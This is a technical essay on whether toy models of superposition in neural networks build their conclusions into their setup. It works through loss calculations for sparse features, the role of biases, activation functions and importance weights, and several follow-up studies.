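# Whether toy models of superposition assume their conclusions

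## The 2022 toy model and the charge of circularity

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, with one list per layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how the network uses them to produce its output. This would be easiest if every neuron (one entry in a list) tracked one recognizable property of the input, called a feature, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's snout, or the fact that a sentence is in French. Some neurons in image classifiers do track a single feature, but many don't, and neurons that do are rare in language models. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations covering more than half of a neuron's variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A neuron that responds to several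 unrelated features, such as poetry and dice, is called polysemantic.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, gave the superposition hypothesis the form in which researchers now discuss it. The hypothesis starts from the idea that a network represents features as directions in the space of activations, and that these directions need not line up with neurons. Suppose a layer has m neurons, so that its activations form a vector h with m entries. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ in that space, and when the feature is present with strength xᵢ, it adds xᵢWᵢ to h. The usual illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. A space with m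 dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with m. According to the hypothesis, trained networks use such nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

When the directions of two features overlap, reading off one feature also picks up a bit of the other. Sparsity makes this interference tolerable. Most features are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom turn up together, and a nonlinear step can remove the small errors that remain.

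It is easy to run superposition and polysemantic neurons together. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. The converse fails. Take two neurons and two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are at right angles, nothing interferes with anything, and there are as many dimensions as features. For this reason Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition on the directions and leave neurons out of it, following Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. On their definition, features are in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder, from a class that one has to state, recovers each feature to within a tolerance that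 one also has to state. The score for feature i is

R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²] / Var(xᵢ)

where x̂ᵢ is the decoder's estimate. A perfect decoder scores 1, and a decoder that always guesses the average scores 0.

### The setup

Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so it is hard to test the hypothesis that its features outnumber its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training small networks on synthetic data whose features they had defined themselves.

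The input is a vector x with n entries, and each entry xᵢ is a feature by fiat. It equals zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. (It is often handier to speak of the density p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is nonzero.) The network squeezes x into a smaller number m of hidden values and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

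Here W is a matrix whose i-th column is the direction Wᵢ, b is a list of n adjustable offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The experimenter picks the importance weight Iᵢ for each feature, so that errors on some features count more than errors on others. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the whole model has fifteen parameters.

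The authors gave a reason for nearly every choice. They asked the reader to picture x as the activations of a much larger, idealized network with one neuron per feature, which the small network imitates. Three assumptions about real features then shaped the data:

- Features are sparse. Most positions in an image contain no dog head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.
- Features outnumber neurons. Language models know about people of very modest fame, and presumably about more such people than they have neurons.
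- Features vary in importance. To a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart, a floppy-ear detector is worth a lot, while some other detector may hardly lower the loss at all.

The uniform distribution has no such backing, and the authors call it arbitrary. Independence is missing from the list altogether, though the basic experiments draw each feature independently of the rest. (The paper does try some correlated features. Prieto and colleagues have since taken that much further, with words that co-occur in real text.)

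The network's encoder is linear because of the hypothesis itself. If each feature corresponds to a direction, then a linear map is the way to write the compression down. The readout uses the transpose of the same matrix W, which removes any doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. "Toy Models of Superposition" describes this choice as more or less principled, since the transpose of an orthonormal matrix is its inverse and W was expected to be close to orthonormal, and adds that it works in practice. The bias lets the network fill in the average value of a feature it has not stored, and a negative bias also removes small amounts of interference. Real networks apply a nonlinearity when they compute with features, so it seemed right to end the model with a ReLU, which also turned out to determine whether superposition occurs.

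"Toy Models of Superposition" uses two quantities to describe what a trained network has done. The length ‖Wᵢ‖ is close to 1 if the network stores feature i and close to 0 if it drops it. The sum Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)², in which Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one, is zero when feature i has its dimension to itself and grows as other features share it.

With two dimensions and five features of decreasing importance, the network stored more features as sparsity increased. On dense data it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At a sparsity of S = 0.8 it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one dimension, and dropped the fifth. At S = 0.9 it stored all five as a pentagon. A larger network with 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances falling off as 0.7ⁱ also stored more features as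 sparsity increased, and the less important features overlapped first. Without the ReLU, the same network kept only the five most important features at every sparsity.

Later papers still use the 2022 model, so a flaw in its design would affect them too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) calls it the standard theoretical model of superposition and uses it with 100 features and 20 hidden units. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) keeps the same equations, with independent and equally important features, to study when a network represents some of its surplus features and when it represents all of them.

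### The argument for circularity

The charge is that the experimenters built their conclusions into the toy model. Parts of this charge appear in several sources. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), though friendly to this line of work, describes the toy network as "designed to encourage superposition". *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an August 2024 essay by a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, challenges the notion of a feature. Elhage and colleagues had considered three definitions and leaned toward defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they conceded was slightly circular. The essay argues that this definition only makes sense to someone who already grants that such properties exist and that a big enough network would give each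 its own neuron.

Assembled into one argument, the charge runs roughly like this:

1. The features are the input coordinates. The experimenter decides what they are and how many there are, and the network never has to find them.
2. The experimenter makes them sparse and independent, so that two overlapping features are active together with probability only p² (one input in 400, at p = 0.05).
3. The loss rewards the network for copying the features and for nothing else.
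4. The hidden layer is too small to give every feature its own dimension.
5. The encoder is linear, so whatever the network stores, it stores along directions.
6. Therefore the network will store more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions, and nobody learns anything about neural networks by watching it do so.

The first five lines are true, since they describe the setup, but the sixth does not follow from them. The linear baseline, the version without a ReLU, satisfies all five premises and shows no superposition. A bottleneck forces a network to lose something, but the network can drop features instead of superposing them, and the version with a ReLU does this on dense data. Some later descriptions leave out this option. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the model as having to represent all of its features in too few dimensions, and *Stochastic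 Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes it as "forced to 'squeeze'" its representations through the bottleneck.

One can repair the argument by adding the premises that the readout ends in a ReLU and that the features are sparse enough, given their importances, that sharing a dimension adds less to the loss than dropping a feature. Something close to the conclusion then follows, at least for the weights that minimize the loss. But the accusation is now that the authors could have worked out the result beforehand, rather than that they put it in by hand, which is a quite different fault, if it is a fault at all.

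### Stipulated, entailed and training-dependent findings

Here, a finding is *stipulated* if it restates something the experimenter put into the data, the architecture or the loss. The finding that the toy network represents features as directions is stipulated, because the equation h = Wx gives every feature a direction regardless of training.

A definition can also assume the conclusion. Elhage and colleagues write that a linear representation exhibits superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. But WᵀW is an n × n matrix of rank at most m, so it is never invertible when there are more features (n) than dimensions (m). Taken literally, the definition implies that every toy network with a bottleneck exhibits superposition, trained or not, even the one that stores two features at right angles and drops the other three. Elhage and colleagues surely meant it to cover only the features that a network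 actually stores, and they restrict their own measurements accordingly.

A finding is *entailed* if one can derive it from the data distribution, the architecture and the loss without training anything. The behavior of the linear baseline is a good small case. Give every feature an importance of 1 and let the bias take its best value. The expected loss is then

Var(xᵢ) · ‖Id − WᵀW‖² = Var(xᵢ) · [ Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ]

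where Id is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. The first sum is the cost of storing features weakly or not at all. The second is the cost of interference. (Elhage and colleagues arrive at the same two terms, weighted by importance, by adapting an older result on linear networks.) Now, WᵀW has rank at most m, and no matrix of rank m gets closer to the identity than a squared distance of n − m. Dropping n − m features and storing the others at right angles already achieves that distance. So in a linear network overlap can never pay. Sparsity does not help either, because it enters only through the variance out in front, which scales the loss and leaves the best W where it was.

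The result follows from the model's assumptions, so no experiment is needed to establish it, and an experiment that disagreed would have a bug. The result can still be informative, because people are often surprised by what their assumptions entail, which is why they prove theorems. Deriving a finding from assumptions also identifies the conditions under which it holds, so researchers know what to check before applying it elsewhere.

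A finding is *training-dependent* if the setup doesn't determine it and it depends instead on initialization, optimization or finite data. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) accidentally produced an example. Part of its sweep used 20 features and 20 dimensions. In that case, an orthogonal W makes WᵀW the identity and brings the loss to zero, so at the minimum every feature has its own dimension and superposition has no benefit. The first sweep nevertheless classed about 8% of the features as superposed at S = 0.95 and about 82% at S = 0.99, because the networks had not trained for long enough. If the sweep had contained only cases with more features than dimensions, where everyone expects superposition, this error might have been mistaken for a real result.

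A single observation can include both an entailed finding and a training-dependent one. In a comment printed with the 2022 paper, Tom McGrath, then a research scientist at DeepMind, solved the loss exactly for two features in one dimension without biases. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss has two separate minima, even after allowing for the symmetry that flips the signs of both weights. The existence of two minima is entailed, but which one a run reaches depends on training. McGrath noted that the better minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction.

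Classifying a finding as stipulated, entailed or training-dependent does not settle whether it transfers to networks trained on text or images. A stipulated finding may well be true of those networks, but the toy model provides no evidence that it is. An entailed finding transfers if its conditions hold there, which has to be checked empirically against real features and losses. A training-dependent finding also requires the training to be similar in whatever respect produced it. A toy result can therefore be entailed and still be relevant to real networks, while one that took gradient descent to produce may not generalize.

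### The existence-proof reply

Elhage and colleagues claimed less than the charge of circularity suggests. They described their main contribution as a direct demonstration that superposition occurs in artificial neural networks given "a relatively natural setup", which suggested to them that it may also occur in practice. In the web version, they go further and write that sparse structure in superposition is in this case the "ground truth" of the model, and more than a useful way to interpret it after the fact. That claim is fair, but it is partly stipulated. The features are the truth about the data because Elhage and colleagues defined them, while the trained weights show that the network stored them with overlap.

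*Toy Models of Superposition* states that it is very unclear what to generalize from its networks to real ones. It offers a guess that superposition itself will carry over, along with the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, but expresses much less confidence about the geometry and the learning dynamics. It suggests that the pentagons and related shapes may be "too elegant to be true", and it lists "How realistic are these toy models?" among its open questions.

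*Toy Models of Superposition* answers the charge, in so far as it answers it, through the order of its argument. For anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously, the paper argues, a natural first question is whether neural networks can represent more features than they have neurons. If they can't, the hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed". On this view the paper deliberately tests the most favorable case first, because a failure there would count against the hypothesis everywhere else.

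The reply does establish that a single ReLU is enough to overturn the intuition from linear models that m dimensions hold only the top m principal components. No experiment was needed to show that suitable weights exist, since one can write them down by hand (for two features in one dimension, W = [1, −1] works). The training runs show that gradient descent finds such weights, which nothing in the setup guaranteed. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced the basic results from clean code, so a bug in the original implementation is unlikely to explain them.

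It is less clear how much the experiment put the hypothesis at risk. Work on compressed sensing in the mid-2000s had already established that one can often recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. For a vector with k nonzero entries out of n, on the order of k log(n/k) measurements suffice. The recovery algorithms in that field are much stronger than one linear layer and a ReLU, as "Toy Models of Superposition" points out, so the toy network could have failed. If it had, a defender of superposition could reasonably have blamed the weak readout, and the hypothesis would probably have survived, so "comfortably dismissed" looks too strong.

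Toy networks of this kind would form antipodal pairs on sparse data whether or not language models store anything that way, so observing the pairs barely favors the hypothesis that language models use superposition over its rivals. The result does show that superposition is possible, when it might have been impossible, but repeating the experiment under the same conditions adds no further support.

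It remains open whether the conditions hold in a trained language model. Such a model does not receive ready-made features as input, and its loss measures how well it predicts the next word, not how well it copies features through a bottleneck. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, finds superposition a useful theory in practice but says it "still isn't that tested". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats superposition as a hypothesis, not an established fact about large language models.

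Elhage and colleagues connected their toy model to real networks by comparing its predictions with earlier observations of polysemantic neurons. Some of the toy networks mix clean and polysemantic neurons, as real layers often do. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, which fits the model if features in later layers are rarer. I think this connection is weak on both the toy-model side and the real-network side.

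Rotating orthogonal features also makes neurons polysemantic, so polysemantic neurons are poor evidence of superposition in particular. The basic toy model provides no evidence about neurons, because rotating its hidden layer leaves WᵀW, and therefore the output, unchanged, and so no hidden unit has a special status. The polysemantic neurons come from variants with a ReLU on the hidden layer. The rarity of later features is an inference from examples (floppy ears are less common than edges), not a measurement.

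Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, similarly try to connect the toy model to a real network, using the same equations. They use 100 features, 20 dimensions and a density of 0.02, and compare the effective weights WᵀW with weights that earlier work had measured in a small language model. The histograms look alike. So do scatter plots comparing weights across training runs, in which large weights agree between runs but the small ones caused by interference do not. However, they stopped training early because the under-trained networks resembled the real one better, and to get a closer match they moved to a more complicated toy model and had to search for suitable settings. A resemblance achieved by tuning shows that interference could produce the pattern, but it does not rule out other causes. They ask readers to trust the results no more than a colleague's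 preliminary results at a lab meeting.

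## Two features in one dimension: sparsity, importance, readout and loss

Superposition lowers the loss when features are sparse enough, and with two features and one hidden dimension, one can calculate by hand how sparse they must be. Elhage and colleagues used this smallest case for their phase diagram, a map of which arrangement of weights has the lowest loss at each combination of sparsity and importance. The case is also useful for testing assumptions, because one can change a single assumption and recompute the answer in a few lines.

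### Dropping a feature or sharing the dimension

With one hidden dimension, W is a pair of numbers [w₁, w₂], and the hidden layer is the number h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With the biases at zero for now, the network reconstructs the two features as ReLU(w₁h) and ReLU(w₂h). The features have density p and uniform nonzero values, as in the 2022 setup, so the average of xᵢ² is p/3. Feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I.

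Elhage and colleagues compare three settings of the weights:

- W = [1, 0] copies feature 1 perfectly and always outputs zero for feature 2. The loss is Ip/3.
- W = [0, 1] drops feature 1 instead. The loss is p/3.
- W = [1, −1] stores both features as an antipodal pair, so that h = x₁ − x₂.

With the antipodal pair, if only feature 1 is active, h equals x₁, the first output is x₁, and the second is ReLU(−x₁), which is zero. Both outputs are correct. They are also correct when only feature 2 is active, so errors occur only when both features are active. For example, if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each has an error of 0.3. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

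Sharing therefore beats dropping the less important feature when

p < 2·min(1, I) / (1 + I)

At I = 1 and p = 0.1, dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.033, and the pair gives 0.0033. With equal importances, the pair has the lower loss at every density below 1. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, this is true only for densities below 2/11, or about 0.18.

Sparsity favors sharing because the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p². The loss from dropping features also scales linearly with p in larger networks. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) finds that, in a network with d hidden dimensions, the best linear code and the best code without overlap both have a loss of order pd.

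If the features have different densities, p₁ and p₂, the pair's loss is p₁p₂(1 + I)/6, which is lower than the loss from dropping feature 2 when p₁ < 2I/(1 + I). This condition doesn't depend on p₂, because making feature 2 rarer reduces the benefit of storing it and the damage it does to feature 1 in equal proportion. For a given I, whether feature 2 is stored alongside feature 1 therefore depends on how often feature 1 is active. The toy model doesn't show that rare features, as such, are the ones that end up in superposition.

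For their diagram, Elhage and colleagues varied I from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram had the same regions as one calculated from the loss formulas. They then did the same for three features in two dimensions, with importances 1, 1 and I. The feature with importance I can either share a dimension with one of the others, for a loss of p²(1 + I)/6, or have its own dimension while the other two share, for a loss of p²/3. The second arrangement has the lower loss whenever I is above 1, so the formulas alone show that the two least important features share a dimension.

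The phase boundary is therefore an entailed finding. Training may fail to reach the boundary but can't move it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measures it on other axes, using 20 hidden dimensions and 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as many equally important features. With more features per dimension, superposition starts to dominate at lower sparsity.

Elhage and colleagues observe that the loss curves for dropping and sharing cross, which puts a kink in the lowest achievable loss. For I below 1, the slope of that loss with respect to p falls from 2I/3 to I/3 at the boundary. The kink doesn't by itself establish that the boundary marks a real phase change, because any two curves that cross at different slopes produce one. The calculation also compares only three weight settings that the authors picked beforehand, so it leaves open what happens when the weights can take any value.

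### McGrath's exact solution and the role of the bias

McGrath's exact solution of this case also omits biases, but it lets w₁ and w₂ take any value. He wrote the zeros in the data as delta functions (spikes of probability at a single point) and replaced each ReLU with an integral over only the inputs that make its argument positive. The resulting ordinary integral gives the whole loss surface. He found that the best weights often differ in size from those in the hand-picked list.

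Just past the boundary, at I = 0.1 and p = 0.2, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of 0.00667 and the exact pair [1, −1] gives 0.00733. The intermediate setting [1.05, −0.7] gives 0.00655, which is lower than both. McGrath found that in part of the diagram, the minimum moves smoothly through such intermediate weights as sparsity changes. This accounts for a blurry patch in the trained diagram near the point where the three regions meet.

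McGrath's solution also contains an arrangement that nobody had listed. When features are dense and both are important, the best weights are close to w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. The hidden number is then proportional to x₁ + x₂, and both outputs equal the average (x₁ + x₂)/2. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime because the hidden number gives the total but not each feature's contribution. At I = 1 the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss for the pair [1, −1] when p is above 4/7. On fully dense data, with p = 1, dropping and sharing each have a loss of 1/3, while the confused code has a loss of only 1/12. The change from the antipodal pair to the confused code appears to be discontinuous. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realized such a solution could occur without correlated features.

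However, the confused code owes much of its advantage to the missing biases. Suppose the network may add a constant to each output, as in the full 2022 model. After dropping feature 2, it can output that feature's average value, p/2, instead of zero. The cost of dropping falls from the mean square of the feature to its variance:

Ip/3 → I(p/3 − p²/4)

At I = 1 this equals the loss of the confused code. Adding a bias lowers the loss of the code that drops a feature, because that code's average output was wrong, but it doesn't help the confused code, whose outputs are already right on average. With biases, dropping the less important feature gives the lower loss at any other I.

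The free bias also moves the boundary of superposition. Compared with a pair that has zero bias, dropping a feature now gives lower loss from p = 4/7 upward, whereas before it never did at equal importances. The pair can use a bias too. Its outputs are too low when both features are active, so the best bias is positive (about 0.15 near the boundary), and with the weights held at 1 and −1 this raises the boundary to roughly p = 0.63. So a detail as minor as the bias determines whether dense features share a dimension, although at p = 0.1 dropping a feature gives about nine or ten times the loss of sharing under every one of these rules.

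### Feature values and linear readouts

The table repeats the calculation for other choices, all with equal importances and the weights from the original list. Where the setup allows biases, only the dropped feature has one.

| Setup | Dropping one feature | Antipodal pair | The pair wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, values between 0 and 1, no bias | p/3 | p²/3 | p < 1 |
| ReLU, values between 0 and 1, free bias | p/3 − p²/4 | p²/3 | p < 4/7 |
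| ReLU, values 0 or 1, no bias | p | 2p² | p < 1/2 |
| ReLU, values 0 or 1, free bias | p − p² | 2p² | p < 1/3 |
| Linear readout, values between 0 and 1, no bias | p/3 | 2p/3 | never |
| ReLU, values between −1 and 1, no bias | p/2 | 2p/3 | never |

Shi and colleagues consider features that are either off or on at full strength. Two active features then cancel completely, so h is zero and the readout is the same as if both were off. With graded values, the larger feature partly survives, which is why the boundary is at a higher density for graded values. At p = 0.1, the pair recovers each on/off feature with an R² of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for graded values. The uniform distribution, described as arbitrary in the 2022 paper, therefore changes the numbers but not the effect of sparsity.

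Without the ReLU, the outputs of the pair become x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so whenever feature 1 is active, the second output is wrong by the full value of x₁. The loss is (1 + I)p/3, which at every density is more than the loss from dropping either feature. It has no p² term, so greater sparsity can't make the pair the better choice.

Part of this penalty comes from tied weights, which use the transpose of the encoder as the readout. The case for tying, spelled out in the forum explainer *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, assumes that the columns of W are nearly orthonormal, but in an antipodal pair they are as far from orthogonal as possible. A separate linear readout can output h/2 for feature 1 and −h/2 for feature 2, plus constants. If the tied readout can also add constants, the separate readout has half its loss, which makes sharing the dimension as good as dropping a feature, but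 no better. Shi and colleagues note that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Linda and Phil studied the same problem experimentally in a 2026 forum post, arguing that squared error is an unusually bad loss for toy models of superposition. They trained linear autoencoders with separate encoder and readout matrices to pass three, four or five on/off features through two dimensions, and ran each setup five times with each of four losses. With one feature active at a time, squared error was the only loss that produced no clear pattern, and it sometimes left two features nearly on top of each other. Cross-entropy, the loss normally used to train classifiers and language models, gave the clearest superposition.

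The algebra explains why the pattern is missing. For T features in D dimensions with one active at a time, Linda and Phil calculated the squared error for several encodings: keeping D features and dropping the rest, merging the features into D groups, and (for the smallest cases) spreading them out as a triangle or a tetrahedron. The error was 1 − D/T for each. They suspected, but did not prove, that this holds for all encodings that use every dimension. It does, because for a given encoder W, the best linear readout makes the overall map from input to output the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the rows of W. The squared distance between the identity and any orthogonal projection of rank D is T − D, whatever the directions. Averaging over the T possible inputs gives 1 − D/T.

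The same argument applies to the independent features of the 2022 data if they all have the same variance and importance and the readout can add constants. The loss is then Var(xᵢ)·(n − m) for every full-rank encoder. So overlap still never reduces a linear network's loss, but with a free readout it doesn't increase the loss either. The directions in the trained network therefore depend on where training started. An experimenter who looked only at the trained weights could easily mistake the effects of random initialization for a learned code.

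Linda and Phil suggest treating the 2022 model's final ReLU as part of its loss. When a feature's true value is zero, only positive outputs then add to the loss. In an antipodal pair, all interference from single features is negative, so it adds nothing. (A fourth-power loss also yields superposition in their linear networks, and a similar change of loss matters for networks that compute with features.) The same assumption can therefore be built into either the readout or the loss. Whether it suits a trained network depends on whether negative interference is harmless to the layers that read the features.

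That depends on the sign of the features as well. If the nonzero values range from −1 to 1 and the ReLU stays, a negative x₁ on its own makes h negative, so the network outputs zero for feature 1 and a positive value for feature 2. The loss of the pair rises to (1 + I)p/3, the same as without a ReLU. Dropping a feature gives a lower loss at every density, even though the ReLU also removes the negative values of the feature that the network keeps. The antipodal trick needs features that are zero or positive. This may be reasonable for a feature like "a dog is present", but it is a substantive assumption, and the 2022 paper doesn't include it in its list of reasons (sparsity, number and varying importance).

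### Activation functions and the kurtosis threshold

Kshitij Sachan, then an intern at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reported in a comment on the 2022 paper that the phase diagrams look quite different depending on the activation function. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) later gave a longer treatment, replacing the ReLU with a square so that the model can be solved by hand.

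In their model the network has to compute a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², from all the features. It has fewer squaring neurons than there are features, and its estimate is the sum of the neurons' outputs plus a bias. The features are independent, with average 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error, once the bias takes its best value, is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here k is the average of xᵢ⁴. For such features, this is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

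These are nearly the same two terms as in the linear baseline, one for storing features at the wrong strength and one for interference, but their relative weight differs. At k = 3 both terms have the factor 2, so the loss reduces to a squared distance between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix, just as in the linear case, and overlap doesn't lower it. When k is above 3, storing a feature at the wrong strength is penalized more than interference, and partial, overlapping storage can lower the loss. When k is at or below 3, the loss is lowest if the network stores the features with the largest vᵢ on their own and ignores the rest.

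For sparse features whose nonzero values are uniform and centered on zero, Scherlis and colleagues calculate a kurtosis of k = 9/(5p). The threshold then falls at p = 0.6, and at p = 0.1 the kurtosis is 18. Their formulas also imply that two features with coefficients 1 and V share one dimension when V lies between 2/(k − 1) and (k − 1)/2. At p = 0.1, that range is about 0.12 to 8.5.

So this model doesn't require sparsity, in the sense of many exact zeros. Features with a Laplace distribution are almost never exactly zero, but their kurtosis is 6, so they would share dimensions in this model. Features can also be negative, because squaring removes the sign. The requirements that values be zero most of the time and never negative, which look essential in the ReLU model, are specific to that model. Sparsity matters in this model because it gives features high kurtosis.

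Scherlis and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each feature uses. Capacity runs from 0 for an ignored feature to 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. If each increase in a feature's capacity lowers the loss by less than the last, the loss is lowest when capacity is divided so that the marginal gains are equal across features. If the gains grow instead, the loss is lowest when some features get a full dimension and others get nothing. Diminishing gains produce superposition and correspond to high kurtosis.

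They then compared trained networks with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU), using both their own task and the 2022 copying task. In all of these networks, a feature that matters very little gets no capacity, and on dense data the switch from no capacity to a full dimension is abrupt. In the copying network, features often stick at half a dimension, the capacity each feature has in an antipodal pair, while in the squaring network capacity changes gradually. With six features in three dimensions, the copying network superposes even features that are orders of magnitude more important than the others. The squaring network never does this, and neither does the copying network when it has five dimensions.

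So the choice of activation function changes the shape of the region where sharing is better, but usually not whether that region exists. The 2022 diagram is therefore not a reliable source of numerical boundaries for language models.

### What importance weights stand for

The other axis of the diagram is importance, which the experimenter sets by putting a weight Iᵢ on each feature in the loss. The loss for a network trained to predict text has no such weights. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a forum post, gives the standard interpretation that a feature in a real model is more important because later layers use it in ways that lower the loss further, and that the importance weights stand in for this effect.

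One can say more exactly what they would have to imitate. Suppose that later layers receive feature values with small errors εᵢ. The prediction loss then changes by approximately

Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to feature i and Hᵢⱼ is its curvature. The toy loss keeps only the terms with i = j and treats ½Hᵢᵢ as a constant Iᵢ. This leaves out three things. The slope terms vanish only if they cancel on average. The cross terms let an error on one feature make an error on another better or worse. And the curvature depends on the input and on the later layers, which are themselves changing during training, partly in response to how the earlier layers store the features.

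The toy result that networks keep the more important features is close to an assumption, because the experimenter wrote the importance ranking into the loss. When features are equally dense, dropping the lowest-ranked one therefore adds the least to the loss. Scherlis and colleagues do somewhat better, since their importance is a coefficient vᵢ in the quantity the network has to compute, and their loss is ordinary squared error. But the experimenter still chooses the coefficients.

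Superposition doesn't require features to differ in importance, as the boundary at I = 1 shows. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, all features are equally important, but there is still a phase in which the network overlaps some features and drops others, leaving their weight vectors at or near zero. The loss can't determine which of these interchangeable features are dropped, so the choice must come from initialization or the particular training data.

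Fixed importance weights look most doubtful where importance depends on context. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of a language model reading either a comedy or a tragedy. Repetition may matter more in a comedy and exclamation marks more in a tragedy, even if both occur equally often in each. One might expect that two features could share a dimension with little loss if they never matter at the same time.

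The post's author trained networks with 20 independent features and 10 hidden dimensions. For each example, the author randomly chose comedy or tragedy, and that choice determined which half of the features had zero importance. The networks represented about 16 to 18 features, and features from the same half were as likely to overlap as features from opposite halves. Networks with fixed importances gave similar results. When the author instead set the feature *values* of one half to zero, the networks represented all 20 features, and no two features from the same half overlapped.

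Both results follow from the setup. If the context is independent of the feature values, the expected loss is the average importance times the average squared error, so importance affects the best weights only through its average. In the two-feature case, an exclamation mark corrupts the value for repetition whether or not exclamation marks matter in that context. Setting the values to zero means the two features are never active together, which removes the pair's entire p² loss. A commenter on the post noticed that the random context was equivalent to fixed weights, and the author agreed that an argument from first principles would have been clearer.

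The experiment is still useful as a step towards real text, where the context is not independent of the words and a network can often detect that it is reading a comedy. The network could then use "repetition in a comedy" and "exclamation mark in a tragedy" as its features, which never occur together. The author suggests that models may do this where they can. If so, one cannot list a network's features first and attach importances to them afterwards, because what matters in each context helps to determine what the features are. The toy model cannot show this because it fixes both lists before training.

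### Counting only the active feature

Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, changed the loss more drastically. They set out to challenge the assumptions that superposition needs an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU and that the number of nearly perpendicular directions limits how many features fit. Their network has 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU. Each training example has one target feature, with a value between 0 and 1. Every other feature is present with probability p (their notation), with a value between 0 and 0.1. The loss is the squared error on the target alone, so the network's outputs for the other 99 features don't affect training.

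At p = 0.95, with nearly all the background features present, the trained network gave each of the 100 features a direction in the plane. Roe and Goldstein then switched on one feature at a time and checked whether its own output was the largest, which it was for 31 of the 100. At p = 0, they could fairly easily get more than 50 to pass this test. They describe the work as about 30 hours of quick experiments, and acknowledge that the loss is partly responsible for the result and may act as a hidden nonlinearity.

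Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who had tried almost the same loss at Apollo Research, objected that it makes the task much too easy. He argued that a network must both store features and read them back with little interference, which includes inactive features appearing active. In his experience, ignoring the inactive features always made such tasks unrealistically easy. Another commenter said that restricting the loss to the target felt like cheating. The authors agreed that their setting is entirely different from the 2022 linear model, but they would not call it cheating, because real models may well have some effective way of handling a lot of interference. They conceded that the experiment works only because it selects just the target.

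A numerical example supports Heimersheim's objection. With two features in one dimension, W = [1, 1] makes both point the same way. If only feature 1 is active and it is the target, the first output is correct. The second output wrongly reports feature 2 at the same strength, but the loss ignores that output, so it is zero even though the two features are indistinguishable. With 100 features and p = 0, *any* set of unit vectors has zero loss, including 100 copies of the same one. If the directions differ after training, it is because they were initialized randomly.

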